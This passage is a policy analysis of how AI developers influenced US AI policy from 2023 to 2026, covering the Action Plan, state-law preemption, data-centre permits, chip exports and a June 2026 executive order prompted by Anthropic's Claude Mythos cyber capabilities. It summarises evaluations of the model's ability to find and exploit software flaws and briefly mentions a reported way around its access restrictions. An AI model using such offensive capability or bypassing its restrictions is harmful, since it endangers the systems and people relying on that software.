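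Biden's order also included measures that civil rights groups and unions had been pressing for. It told agencies to act on discrimination by algorithms in housing and criminal justice, and on the surveillance of workers. Another measure, which made it easier for foreign AI experts to come to the United States, reflected capability urgency. Most of the order's other measures, including the reporting duty, came from concern about harm.

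In 2025 many of the same civil rights groups made much the same arguments to a new administration and got almost nothing. Officials' own views had probably changed with the election, which is a much more likely explanation than the groups losing all the power they had in 2023, as counting matches between requests and policies would imply. Officials' own views could also explain a good part of the developers' success.

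### The submissions of March 2025 and the Action Plan

The White House received 10,068 comments on its plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 of them closely for *The People Have Spoken* (2025) and used a language model to sort the full set by outlook. They found that technology companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation but disagreed on many other points. Civil society groups asked for accountability and protection from harm. Anthropic stood out among the large companies for advocating safety measures.

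OpenAI proposed that companies could volunteer to let the government test their models and to share what they knew about risks. In return, they would get protection from state laws on frontier AI, some protection from liability and an easier route to federal contracts. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that most of the top companies, including OpenAI, had already agreed to such testing under Biden, so OpenAI was offering the government something it largely had.

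Google accepted the idea of federal rules for particular uses of AI but did not want developers held responsible when customers misused their models. Meta spent most of its submission on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and asked the government not to restrict their export. Microsoft emphasised the electricity grid and access to public data. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its ability to test models. It also said the law should eventually require developers to test for critical dangers to national security if there was evidence of such dangers.

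The White House sided with Meta on open models, promising them "a supportive environment". Dinesh infers that Meta heavily influenced this part of the plan, on the mistaken ground that no other top company discussed the subject. In its submission, OpenAI called the choice between open and closed models a false one and said it wanted both, and Carvão and colleagues also quote IBM's long defence of openness. A Commerce Department agency had advised against restricting open models a year earlier, under Biden.

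Dinesh has a stronger case on water permits. Section 404 of the Clean Water Act requires builders to get a permit to fill wetlands or streams. Meta asked for a simpler Section 404 process and a nationwide permit for data centres, which would spare each project an individual application. The White House recommended exploring such a permit. It added that the permit should not require builders to notify the government before construction and should cover sites as large as a modern AI data centre, according to the copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

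Presidential advisers seldom think of such details unprompted. In PBS's *The environmental consequences of Big Tech's push to ease regulations*, Wired reporter Molly Taft also singled out the industry's "very specific ask" about the Clean Water Act. This is good evidence that companies helped shape the plan's detailed provisions, but poor evidence that they inflated anyone's sense of urgency, because a company can want an easier wetlands permit whatever it believes about AGI.

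The White House also told agencies to give frontier language models to every employee whose work could benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic had both asked for faster government adoption, which would bring them more government customers. In mid-2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Officials told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. They also ordered studies of AI's effect on employment, another of Anthropic's requests. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said much the same of the institute's submission, citing a proposal to verify where exported chips are. Both organisations have an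 interest in looking influential, and their requests overlapped with those of others. OpenAI, for example, had also proposed federal testing and hardware features to stop the diversion of chips.

Copyright is the clearest case in which the plan disappointed the developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted the government to protect their use of copyrighted work in training as "fair use", which needs no permission or payment, and Meta asked for an executive order to do this. AI Progress (2025), a coalition that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, defended existing copyright law as a foundation for innovation in a separate submission. But more than 400 Hollywood figures asked Trump to keep copyright protections, and News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents publishers, called for voluntary licensing.

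OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers had unlimited data while American ones lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Few requests used urgency about AI capabilities so openly to seek a specific commercial benefit. The Action Plan doesn't mention fair use, an omission that Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called "a surprising snub" to the industry. In a speech the day the plan was released, Trump said AI companies couldn't be expected to pay for every article and book their models learned from. He evidently sympathised with the companies, but he left the question to the courts.

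Most civil society requests fared worse. More than 100 labour, environmental, civil rights and academic groups signed a rival "People's AI action plan", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI Action Plan raises concerns over people's rights*. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights had asked for regular bias audits of AI systems. The White House instead told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk.

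Recommendations also have to be implemented before they become policy. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted 103 recommendations and found that more than half had made publicly verifiable progress by 27 August 2026. "Progress" can mean as little as a request for information, so the developers have had more success getting their requests recommended than getting them implemented.

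### Preemption

OpenAI complained that state legislators had introduced 781 AI bills by early March 2025. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China, and later repeated this warning in its letter to Governor Newsom. Google and Meta also wanted one national approach, as did businesses that build no frontier models. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists Uber and the bank JPMorgan Chase among the companies asking for preemption. Firms that operate in 50 states usually prefer one law, so a company could make this request without believing that powerful AI is near.

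In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Amodei publicly called a ban of that length too blunt. Forty state attorneys general, many of them Republicans, and a group of Republican governors also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

The vote margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had championed it in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise collapsed and defeat was certain. Still, Congress rejected a measure that the developers and the White House had wanted. If company warnings about China had made senators feel more urgency about AI capabilities, that urgency didn't outweigh complaints from their own states.

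Three weeks later the White House tried a weaker method in the Action Plan. It told agencies that fund AI projects to consider a state's AI rules and to limit funding if those rules might make it less effective. A state that gives up the money can keep its law, and the White House also wrote that it would not interfere with "prudent" state laws, so Dinesh is wrong to treat this as preemption in all but name.

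Supporters tried again that autumn to put preemption into the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order could not cancel any state law by itself. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preemption would need an act of Congress.

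In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for national legislation. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* reported the next month that preemption efforts had "repeatedly failed" and that the framework faced "an uphill climb". Congress had passed no such law by early December. The developers had the support of the president, who already shared their view of regulation, but not of Congress, which could pass the law they wanted.

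### Permits, land and public money

Critics of AI hype say that promises of AGI win public money as well as light regulation, and they usually cite Stargate. Trump announced the venture at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, who said they would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The announced money was private, but Trump offered valuable help by proposing to use emergency powers to speed up the electricity supply.

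Companies did much better when they asked for permission to build. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all wanted faster permits for data centres or the power they need. S&P Global reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in May that the company had 872 permit applications outstanding in more than 40 countries. Trump signed an order on permits the day the Action Plan came out. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Seeks to Streamline Federal Permitting for Data Centers*, the order directed the Environmental Protection Agency to change its rules under the main air, water and toxic waste laws to speed up construction.

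The EPA was still doing so in 2026. PBS's *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* describes the agency's proposal to change the federal requirements for public involvement in air permits. The agency expected to finalize the change the following year.

The offer of federal land goes back further, to the Biden administration. In September 2024 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia and senior executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon met Biden's officials to discuss power for data centres. The administration set up a task force on the subject that day. In January 2025 Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to offer land for AI data centres, though developers would have to pay to build them.

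Trump replaced Biden's order in July 2025 but kept the policy, and the Energy Department picked four sites. OpenAI had asked the department for "easy-to-execute lease agreements". Anthropic wanted leases on Defense and Energy Department land so builders could avoid state and local zoning, and warned that China had added over 400 gigawatts of power in a year while the United States had added several dozen.

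Two administrations that disagreed about almost everything else in AI policy both accepted this request. The executives' meeting probably contributed, since the task force followed it so quickly. But anyone could check the figures on power, and officials could see that data centres were short of electricity without knowing when AGI would arrive. Any urgency the companies added here came mostly from evidence that an independent observer would also have found persuasive.

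Direct financial support is a harder test, because it costs the government money and exposes taxpayers to losses. In March 2025 OpenAI listed "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles", government guarantees and promises to buy computing power as ways to finance data centres. In the July order on permits, Trump told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support large data-centre projects financially, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements. These tools are very close to those on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI said the administration had proposed such tools first.

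In a letter of 27 October to the White House science office, OpenAI (2025) praised the Action Plan and recommended closing the gap with China in new electricity supply. It also wanted Congress's 35 percent investment tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centres, AI server makers and parts for the grid. The credit would have been worth $35 billion on $100 billion of qualifying data-centre spending.

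Nine days later Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a conference that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it easier to borrow for chips and data centres. She withdrew the word within hours. David Sacks wrote the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" and that if one of the country's frontier companies failed, others would take its place, though he said the administration wanted to make permits and power generation easier.

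Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. This appears to conflict with the March submission, in which OpenAI asked for "government offtake and guarantees" in a passage about the cost of building data centres. The wording is ambiguous, however, and OpenAI may have meant guaranteed government purchases of computing power rather than a government promise to repay its debts.

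By the end of 2025 the government had not extended the chip credit to data centres or guaranteed OpenAI's borrowing. The tax law of July 2025 let businesses deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they bought it, which benefited data centres along with every other industry that buys machines. The subsidy claim is partly right. Urgency about AI capabilities helped the companies get land, faster permits and customers, but it did not persuade Sacks that any one developer was too important to fail. He would probably have concluded that if he had thought a single company was about to build AGI.

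### Chip exports

Chip exports are the strongest test of whose information officials believed, because Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed export controls, Anthropic supported them, and both appealed to the race with China. Anthropic gave security reasons, but it also had a commercial interest in controls because it buys large amounts of computing power and competes with Chinese developers.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on "AI diffusion" that sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 close allies could import advanced chips without a cap, most other countries faced limits, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from importing them. Nvidia denounced the rule. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, and Google objected that the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies.

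Anthropic wanted the rule tightened. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic thought smugglers might exploit this. It also wanted countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

The Commerce Department withdrew the whole rule in May, two days before companies had to comply, although OpenAI and Microsoft had asked only for a looser version. Dinesh counts export controls as a defeat for Google, OpenAI and Meta because the Action Plan called for stricter enforcement. But by the time the plan came out, the administration had already withdrawn the rule that Google and OpenAI complained about.

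Anthropic had more success at first with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to stay within earlier limits. In March, Anthropic told the White House that the H20 was worse than the H100 for initial model training but excelled at generating text, which newer training methods require in large amounts. In April, the administration began requiring a licence for H20 sales to China, and Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion charge. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dined at Trump's Florida club only days earlier, so personal access did not guarantee the result he wanted.

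In July Huang met Trump again, and within days Nvidia announced that it would get its licences. In August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. Trump went further in December and allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has roughly six times the H20's computing power. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. Amodei compared the policy to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

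Huang had argued that if American companies left the Chinese market, Huawei would take it over and Chinese developers would build on Huawei's chips. In July, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a similar reason for allowing sales, saying he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. But he also linked the decision to trade talks in which China had agreed to supply rare-earth magnets. Huang's argument and the need for magnets were both reasons to allow sales, so nobody outside the talks can say how much each contributed to the decision.

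The reversal is nonetheless the best evidence in this period that a company changed a policy, because officials had decided against Nvidia three months earlier. But Nvidia is not a developer, and its argument would tend to lower officials' urgency about AGI. Anyone who expects Anthropic's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027 should worry a great deal about chips sold to China in 2026, while someone who expects decades of gradual progress should worry more about losing customers to Huawei. By allowing the sales, the administration acted as if it found gradual progress more plausible.

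### Whose requests prevailed

| Request | Made by | Opposed by, or contrary request | Outcome | Kind of urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency for powerful models (2023) | OpenAI, Microsoft | Google preferred existing regulators | Refused; Biden required reports until Trump revoked the order | Risk |
| Federal tests for national security dangers | Anthropic, OpenAI | No major developer | Adopted, but voluntary for companies | Risk |
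| Compulsory tests if critical dangers appear | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted participation to be voluntary | Refused | Risk |
| Monitoring of AI's effect on jobs | Anthropic | No major developer | Adopted | Risk |
| Federal override of state laws on frontier AI | OpenAI, Google, Meta | State officials, civil society groups | Partly adopted by executive order; Congress refused | Capability |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Environmental groups | Adopted | Capability |
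| Federal land for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic | No major developer | Adopted | Capability |
| Support for open models | Meta | Anthropic wanted export limits on some weights | Adopted | Capability |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Publishers, performers | Absent from the Action Plan | Capability |
| Looser limits on chip exports to friendly countries | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Anthropic | Adopted; the whole rule withdrawn | Capability |
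| Controls on H20 sales to China | Anthropic | Nvidia | Adopted in April 2025, reversed in July | Both |
| Public financing for data centres | OpenAI | Sacks rejected a bailout | Partly adopted; no guarantee for OpenAI by the end of 2025 | Capability |
| Chip-factory tax credit for data centres | OpenAI | No major developer | Not adopted by the end of 2025 | Capability |

The last column is a judgement about which belief would give an official the better reason to agree. Either belief could support some requests. Anthropic, for example, wanted to keep chips from China both to preserve an American lead and to prevent military misuse.

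Companies got what they asked for most easily when they all wanted the same thing and it cost the Treasury little, as with permits. When they disagreed, the side that wanted more sales or fewer restrictions usually won, which favoured Meta on open models, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google on exports to friendly countries. Anthropic gave the White House the most explicit near-term forecast of powerful AI of any developer, but it lost the arguments in which that forecast mattered most. This counts against the claim that forecasts of imminent AGI drove policy under Trump. The outcomes fit better with the explanation that officials already wanted American companies to grow quickly and adopted the requests that served that aim.

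On risk, the administration accepted measures that would give it information but refused to place new duties on developers. Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* pointed out that companies still had no obligation to evaluate their models. The White House was willing to bind others, recommending that any institution with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, to keep dangerous germs from people who might misuse them. The June 2026 executive order also placed no new duties on developers, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ruled out mandatory licensing.

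Officials had been warned of serious risks before they chose voluntary testing in July, so companies' silence about danger doesn't fully explain the policy. In March, Anthropic told the White House that its newest model had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development, and that government testers in the United States and Britain had helped to confirm this. OpenAI also acknowledged that frontier models could worsen cyber, biological and nuclear risks, although its 15-page submission uses the word "safety" only three times, once in the name of a government institute. Platformer found that Meta's submission doesn't use the word at all.

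## The Claude Mythos briefings and the executive order of June 2026

The Trump administration treated most fears about AI as exaggerated until April 2026, when Anthropic told officials that its newest model could break into much of the world's software. Within weeks the vice president was alarmed and the White House was drafting an executive order on advanced AI. It is easier than in earlier episodes to tell whether the company exaggerated, whether officials overreacted and who shaped the policy, because independent testers examined Anthropic's claim and both the rejected and the signed versions of the order are public.

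### Anthropic's announcement

Anthropic introduced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Exploiting a flaw is a separate skill from finding it, because it requires building an attack that works.

According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos had combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

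The software's maintainers had already patched these examples. For many of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases it, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the document existed in April and hasn't changed since.

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. It said wider release would have to wait for better safeguards.

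In the announcement, Anthropic appealed to both kinds of urgency. It warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies and national security could be severe. It also wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

### The warnings to banks and Vance's call

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks the same day. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they arranged the meeting at short notice, while many of the executives were in Washington for another event, and urged the banks to protect their systems. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said "There's definitely a sense of urgency," according to Claims Journal's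 *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Canada's central bank met the country's major lenders about Mythos the same week.

Bessent and Powell must have relied largely on private information, because the bank meeting took place on the day the public learned of the model's abilities. Anthropic said it had been discussing Mythos with American officials. The timing supports the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's inference that the meeting was "undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions".

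Later in April, Vice President Vance held a call with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google and Microsoft. He told them that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments weren't equipped to cope. "We all need to work together on this," he said. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026), who describe the call in the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, report that a White House briefing had contributed to Vance's concern, but they don't say who gave it.

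The administration had little reason to do Anthropic a favour. Earlier that year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the two sides were fighting over the label in court. Officials could also try the model themselves. According to Platformer, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos by early May to look for flaws in Microsoft products.

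The White House now considered reviewing powerful models before their release, an idea it had rejected when it revoked Biden's order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Hassett went further in public, comparing the likely process to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Allies of the administration objected, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles posted that the administration aimed to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy".

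### The cancelled signing of 21 May

By the third week of May, officials had drafted an order that would let developers volunteer their most capable models for government testing. The White House invited company leaders to watch President Trump sign it on Thursday, 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

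David Sacks had left his post as the president's AI adviser in March but still had influence with Trump. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated that he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory. One official said that Sacks had called the president "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the signing.

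The roles of Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are less certain. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reports that both men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, and the Washington Post reported that they helped persuade him. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that both denied it. Musk said that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said that Zuckerberg's conversation also came afterwards.

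Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source told Axios that he "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* mentions a less flattering explanation from Politico, that the top chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

### The two texts compared

Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The White House text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is almost identical to the May draft that Gizmodo published.

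| Part of the order | What both versions contain | Change in June |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1: purpose | Praise for light regulation; AI brings "new national security considerations" | Minor wording |
| Section 2: defending computer systems | Agencies strengthen military and civilian systems; the Treasury leads a clearinghouse to find and patch flaws; government hires more cybersecurity staff | Minor wording |
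| Section 3, opening: who designs the testing scheme | The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, consulting White House officials and the government's standards agency | Consultation with the standards agency now goes through the commerce secretary |
| Section 3(a): which models count | The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of hacking ability | None |
| Section 3(b): early access | Developers may give the government a model before "other trusted partners" receive it | Up to 90 days becomes up to 30 |
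| Section 3(b): choice of partners | Developers and the government choose them together | None |
| Section 3(c): licensing | Nothing in the section authorises compulsory licences or approval before release | None |
| Section 4: crime | Prosecutors give priority to AI-assisted hacking | None |
| Section 5: general provisions | Standard legal terms | Minor wording |

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) considers the shorter access period the only substantive difference. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR also counts the commerce secretary's new role as substantive.

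Even shortening the period made less difference than it might seem, because both limits are maximums in a voluntary scheme. A developer could have offered the government two weeks, or nothing, under either version. The period ends when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it, although many news reports described the period as time before public release.

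Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source who said that Sacks had secured a voluntary scheme, limited it to advanced models, shortened the access period and pushed for the ban on compulsory licensing. But the May draft was already voluntary, covered only the most capable models and contained the licensing ban word for word. Sacks may have won those points while officials were writing the draft, but stopping the signing could have gained him only the shorter access period.

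### What independent tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first detailed government tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI relied on Anthropic for access to the model but used its own tests. Some were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a target to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

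AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

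The simulation was easier than many real attacks. Mythos started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether it could break into well-defended ones.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version finished the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed that simulation every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company-network attack in three of ten attempts, matching AISI's first result for Mythos.

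AISI had estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both far exceeded that trend, but they scored too close to the top of the scale to measure by how much. Only six of the tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on 11 June, combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of which measured skill at exploiting flaws. On the combined measure, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had found the two models equal because they looked at an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received. AISI's first results therefore probably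 understated the abilities of the partners' version.

Epoch was much less sure that Mythos was a large advance at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

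A test by the security company XBOW came closer to a direct comparison. Mythos missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. XBOW called this a major advance, but also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

### The AISLE and curl objections

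AISLE, a security company with its own AI system for finding flaws, challenged the idea that Mythos was unique. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, it reported giving eight other models code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. All eight, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Another small model worked out the main part of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

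However, AISLE had first picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of the work of finding a flaw. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* also pointed to false alarms. The models flagged the flaw in all 18 trials on flawed code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of 18 trials on safe code. If one piece of code in a thousand had a flaw, a tool with that error rate would raise about 666 false alarms for every real flaw it found.

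AISLE answered part of this criticism in *System Over Model*. It ran small models across whole codebases without choosing the code in advance, and they repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw. They also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed, though in OpenBSD they had produced only unconfirmed candidates. This is good evidence that small models could already find some serious flaws, but it doesn't show that they could exploit them as well as Mythos could. Epoch found the clearest advance in exploitation.

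The other objection came from Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. He accepted an offer to have Mythos examine curl's code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) stresses that Mythos found only one. Epoch reports that the flaw was minor, that Mythos also raised four false alarms, and that Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools.

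Curl is an unusually hard test because experts and other AI tools had already searched it heavily. Epoch inferred that those tools had found everything Mythos could find. But in October, curl's developers prepared a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including one serious enough to bring the release date forward, as Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Some may have been in newer code, but the total makes it less likely that Mythos found so little simply because nothing was left to find.

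In November an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 security flaws in curl. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all minor, and judged another 36 to be ordinary bugs. He thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its own standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so this isn't a second test of Mythos. It is still a reason for caution about totals that depend on early judgements of severity. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

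### Whether Anthropic's claim was sound

Anthropic's claim about exploiting flaws has held up well. AISI and Epoch both found a clear advance over earlier models. The claim about finding flaws was right that Mythos was very good at it, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared it to elite human researchers. But a reader of the announcement could easily have thought that Mythos had created this danger, when older and cheaper models already posed part of it.

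Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread also proved right, since GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos within weeks. OpenAI's chief executive had dismissed the presentation of Mythos as marketing, but the company soon restricted access to its own most advanced hacking model. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's testing for Glasswing, said that within a year Mythos would "probably look quite dumb" beside newer models. He said the point was to prepare for AI models that outdo some of the best human experts at skills that can help or harm.

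The predicted harm is harder to assess. Epoch noted sceptics' point that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5, but it found that the version of Mythos partners used was considerably better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. It thought companies would have to patch software much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks if such a model were widely available. The restriction on Mythos was meant to prevent such a rise, so the lack of one can't show that Anthropic exaggerated.

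### Whether officials overreacted

On 7 April, Bessent and Powell couldn't have read the AISI or Epoch reports, so the independent baseline for that day has to come from what outsiders thought at the time. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, titled a post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). One developer isn't a consensus, but meeting with bankers who were already in town was a precaution that took little effort, and it would have been reasonable even if Anthropic had somewhat overstated the danger.

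AISI's results supported Vance's fears for small institutions better than fears for the largest banks, which presumably have much stronger defences. His mention of water plants went a little beyond the early evidence, because Mythos at first failed the industrial simulation, but the May results made that threat more plausible. The Journal's sources said some officials and congressional aides worried about an overreaction. Vance's concern was justified by the evidence about Mythos's abilities.

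The White House's request that Anthropic not widen access is harder to defend. The company wanted to expand access from roughly 50 organisations to 120, and Glasswing existed to help defenders, so every week of delay left some of them without the tool. Officials had reason to be careful, because each new user adds a chance of theft or misuse. They also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the added organisations and government customers, which the company denied. On 2 June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations.

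Kahn reports that officials examined OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5 less closely, though that model was almost as capable as Mythos in some tests. This suggests that officials were responding to Anthropic's dramatic announcement as well as to measured ability. If so, the announcement probably inflated concern about Mythos relative to GPT-5.5, even though concern about this class of models was reasonable.

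Sacks accepted that worries about Mythos were legitimate. He objected that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public. That was true in May, but the country's protection depended on each company's judgement, and a later developer might release such a model.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newly released models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Another company had apparently warned the department of a way around the models' restrictions, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The classified testing process did not yet exist. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) argued that the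 country had no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk. Without one, officials had to decide how far to trust a company's report about a competitor's or supplier's product.

### Which companies moved the order

Anthropic did more than anyone else to put the order on the agenda, by building Mythos and showing officials what it could do. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* argues that opponents of regulation had a sympathetic president and direct access to him, but still lost because the model's abilities mattered more than their lobbying. The change from the administration's 2025 position is hard to explain without Mythos, though "inevitable" is too strong for an order that Trump cancelled once.

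Opponents gained a twelve-day delay and a shorter access period. Pigman cites reports that technology companies wanted the period cut from 90 days to 14. The final period was 30 days, which gave them about four-fifths of the cut they wanted. The reports don't establish which companies asked for this. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support for voluntary testing, and Musk and Zuckerberg deny influencing the decision. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works for BGR, wrote that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

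A 90-day period would have had disadvantages. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledge that a participating company would release its models later than one that did not take part, and that government testers might not keep up. They note that developers recently released six models in three months. An official could accept everything Anthropic had reported about Mythos and still prefer 30 days.

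Sacks opposed the rule by arguing that reviews would slow American companies and help China. That made acting on the danger look like a worse option, but it didn't play down the danger itself. As far as anyone has reported, he didn't tell Trump that Mythos was harmless.

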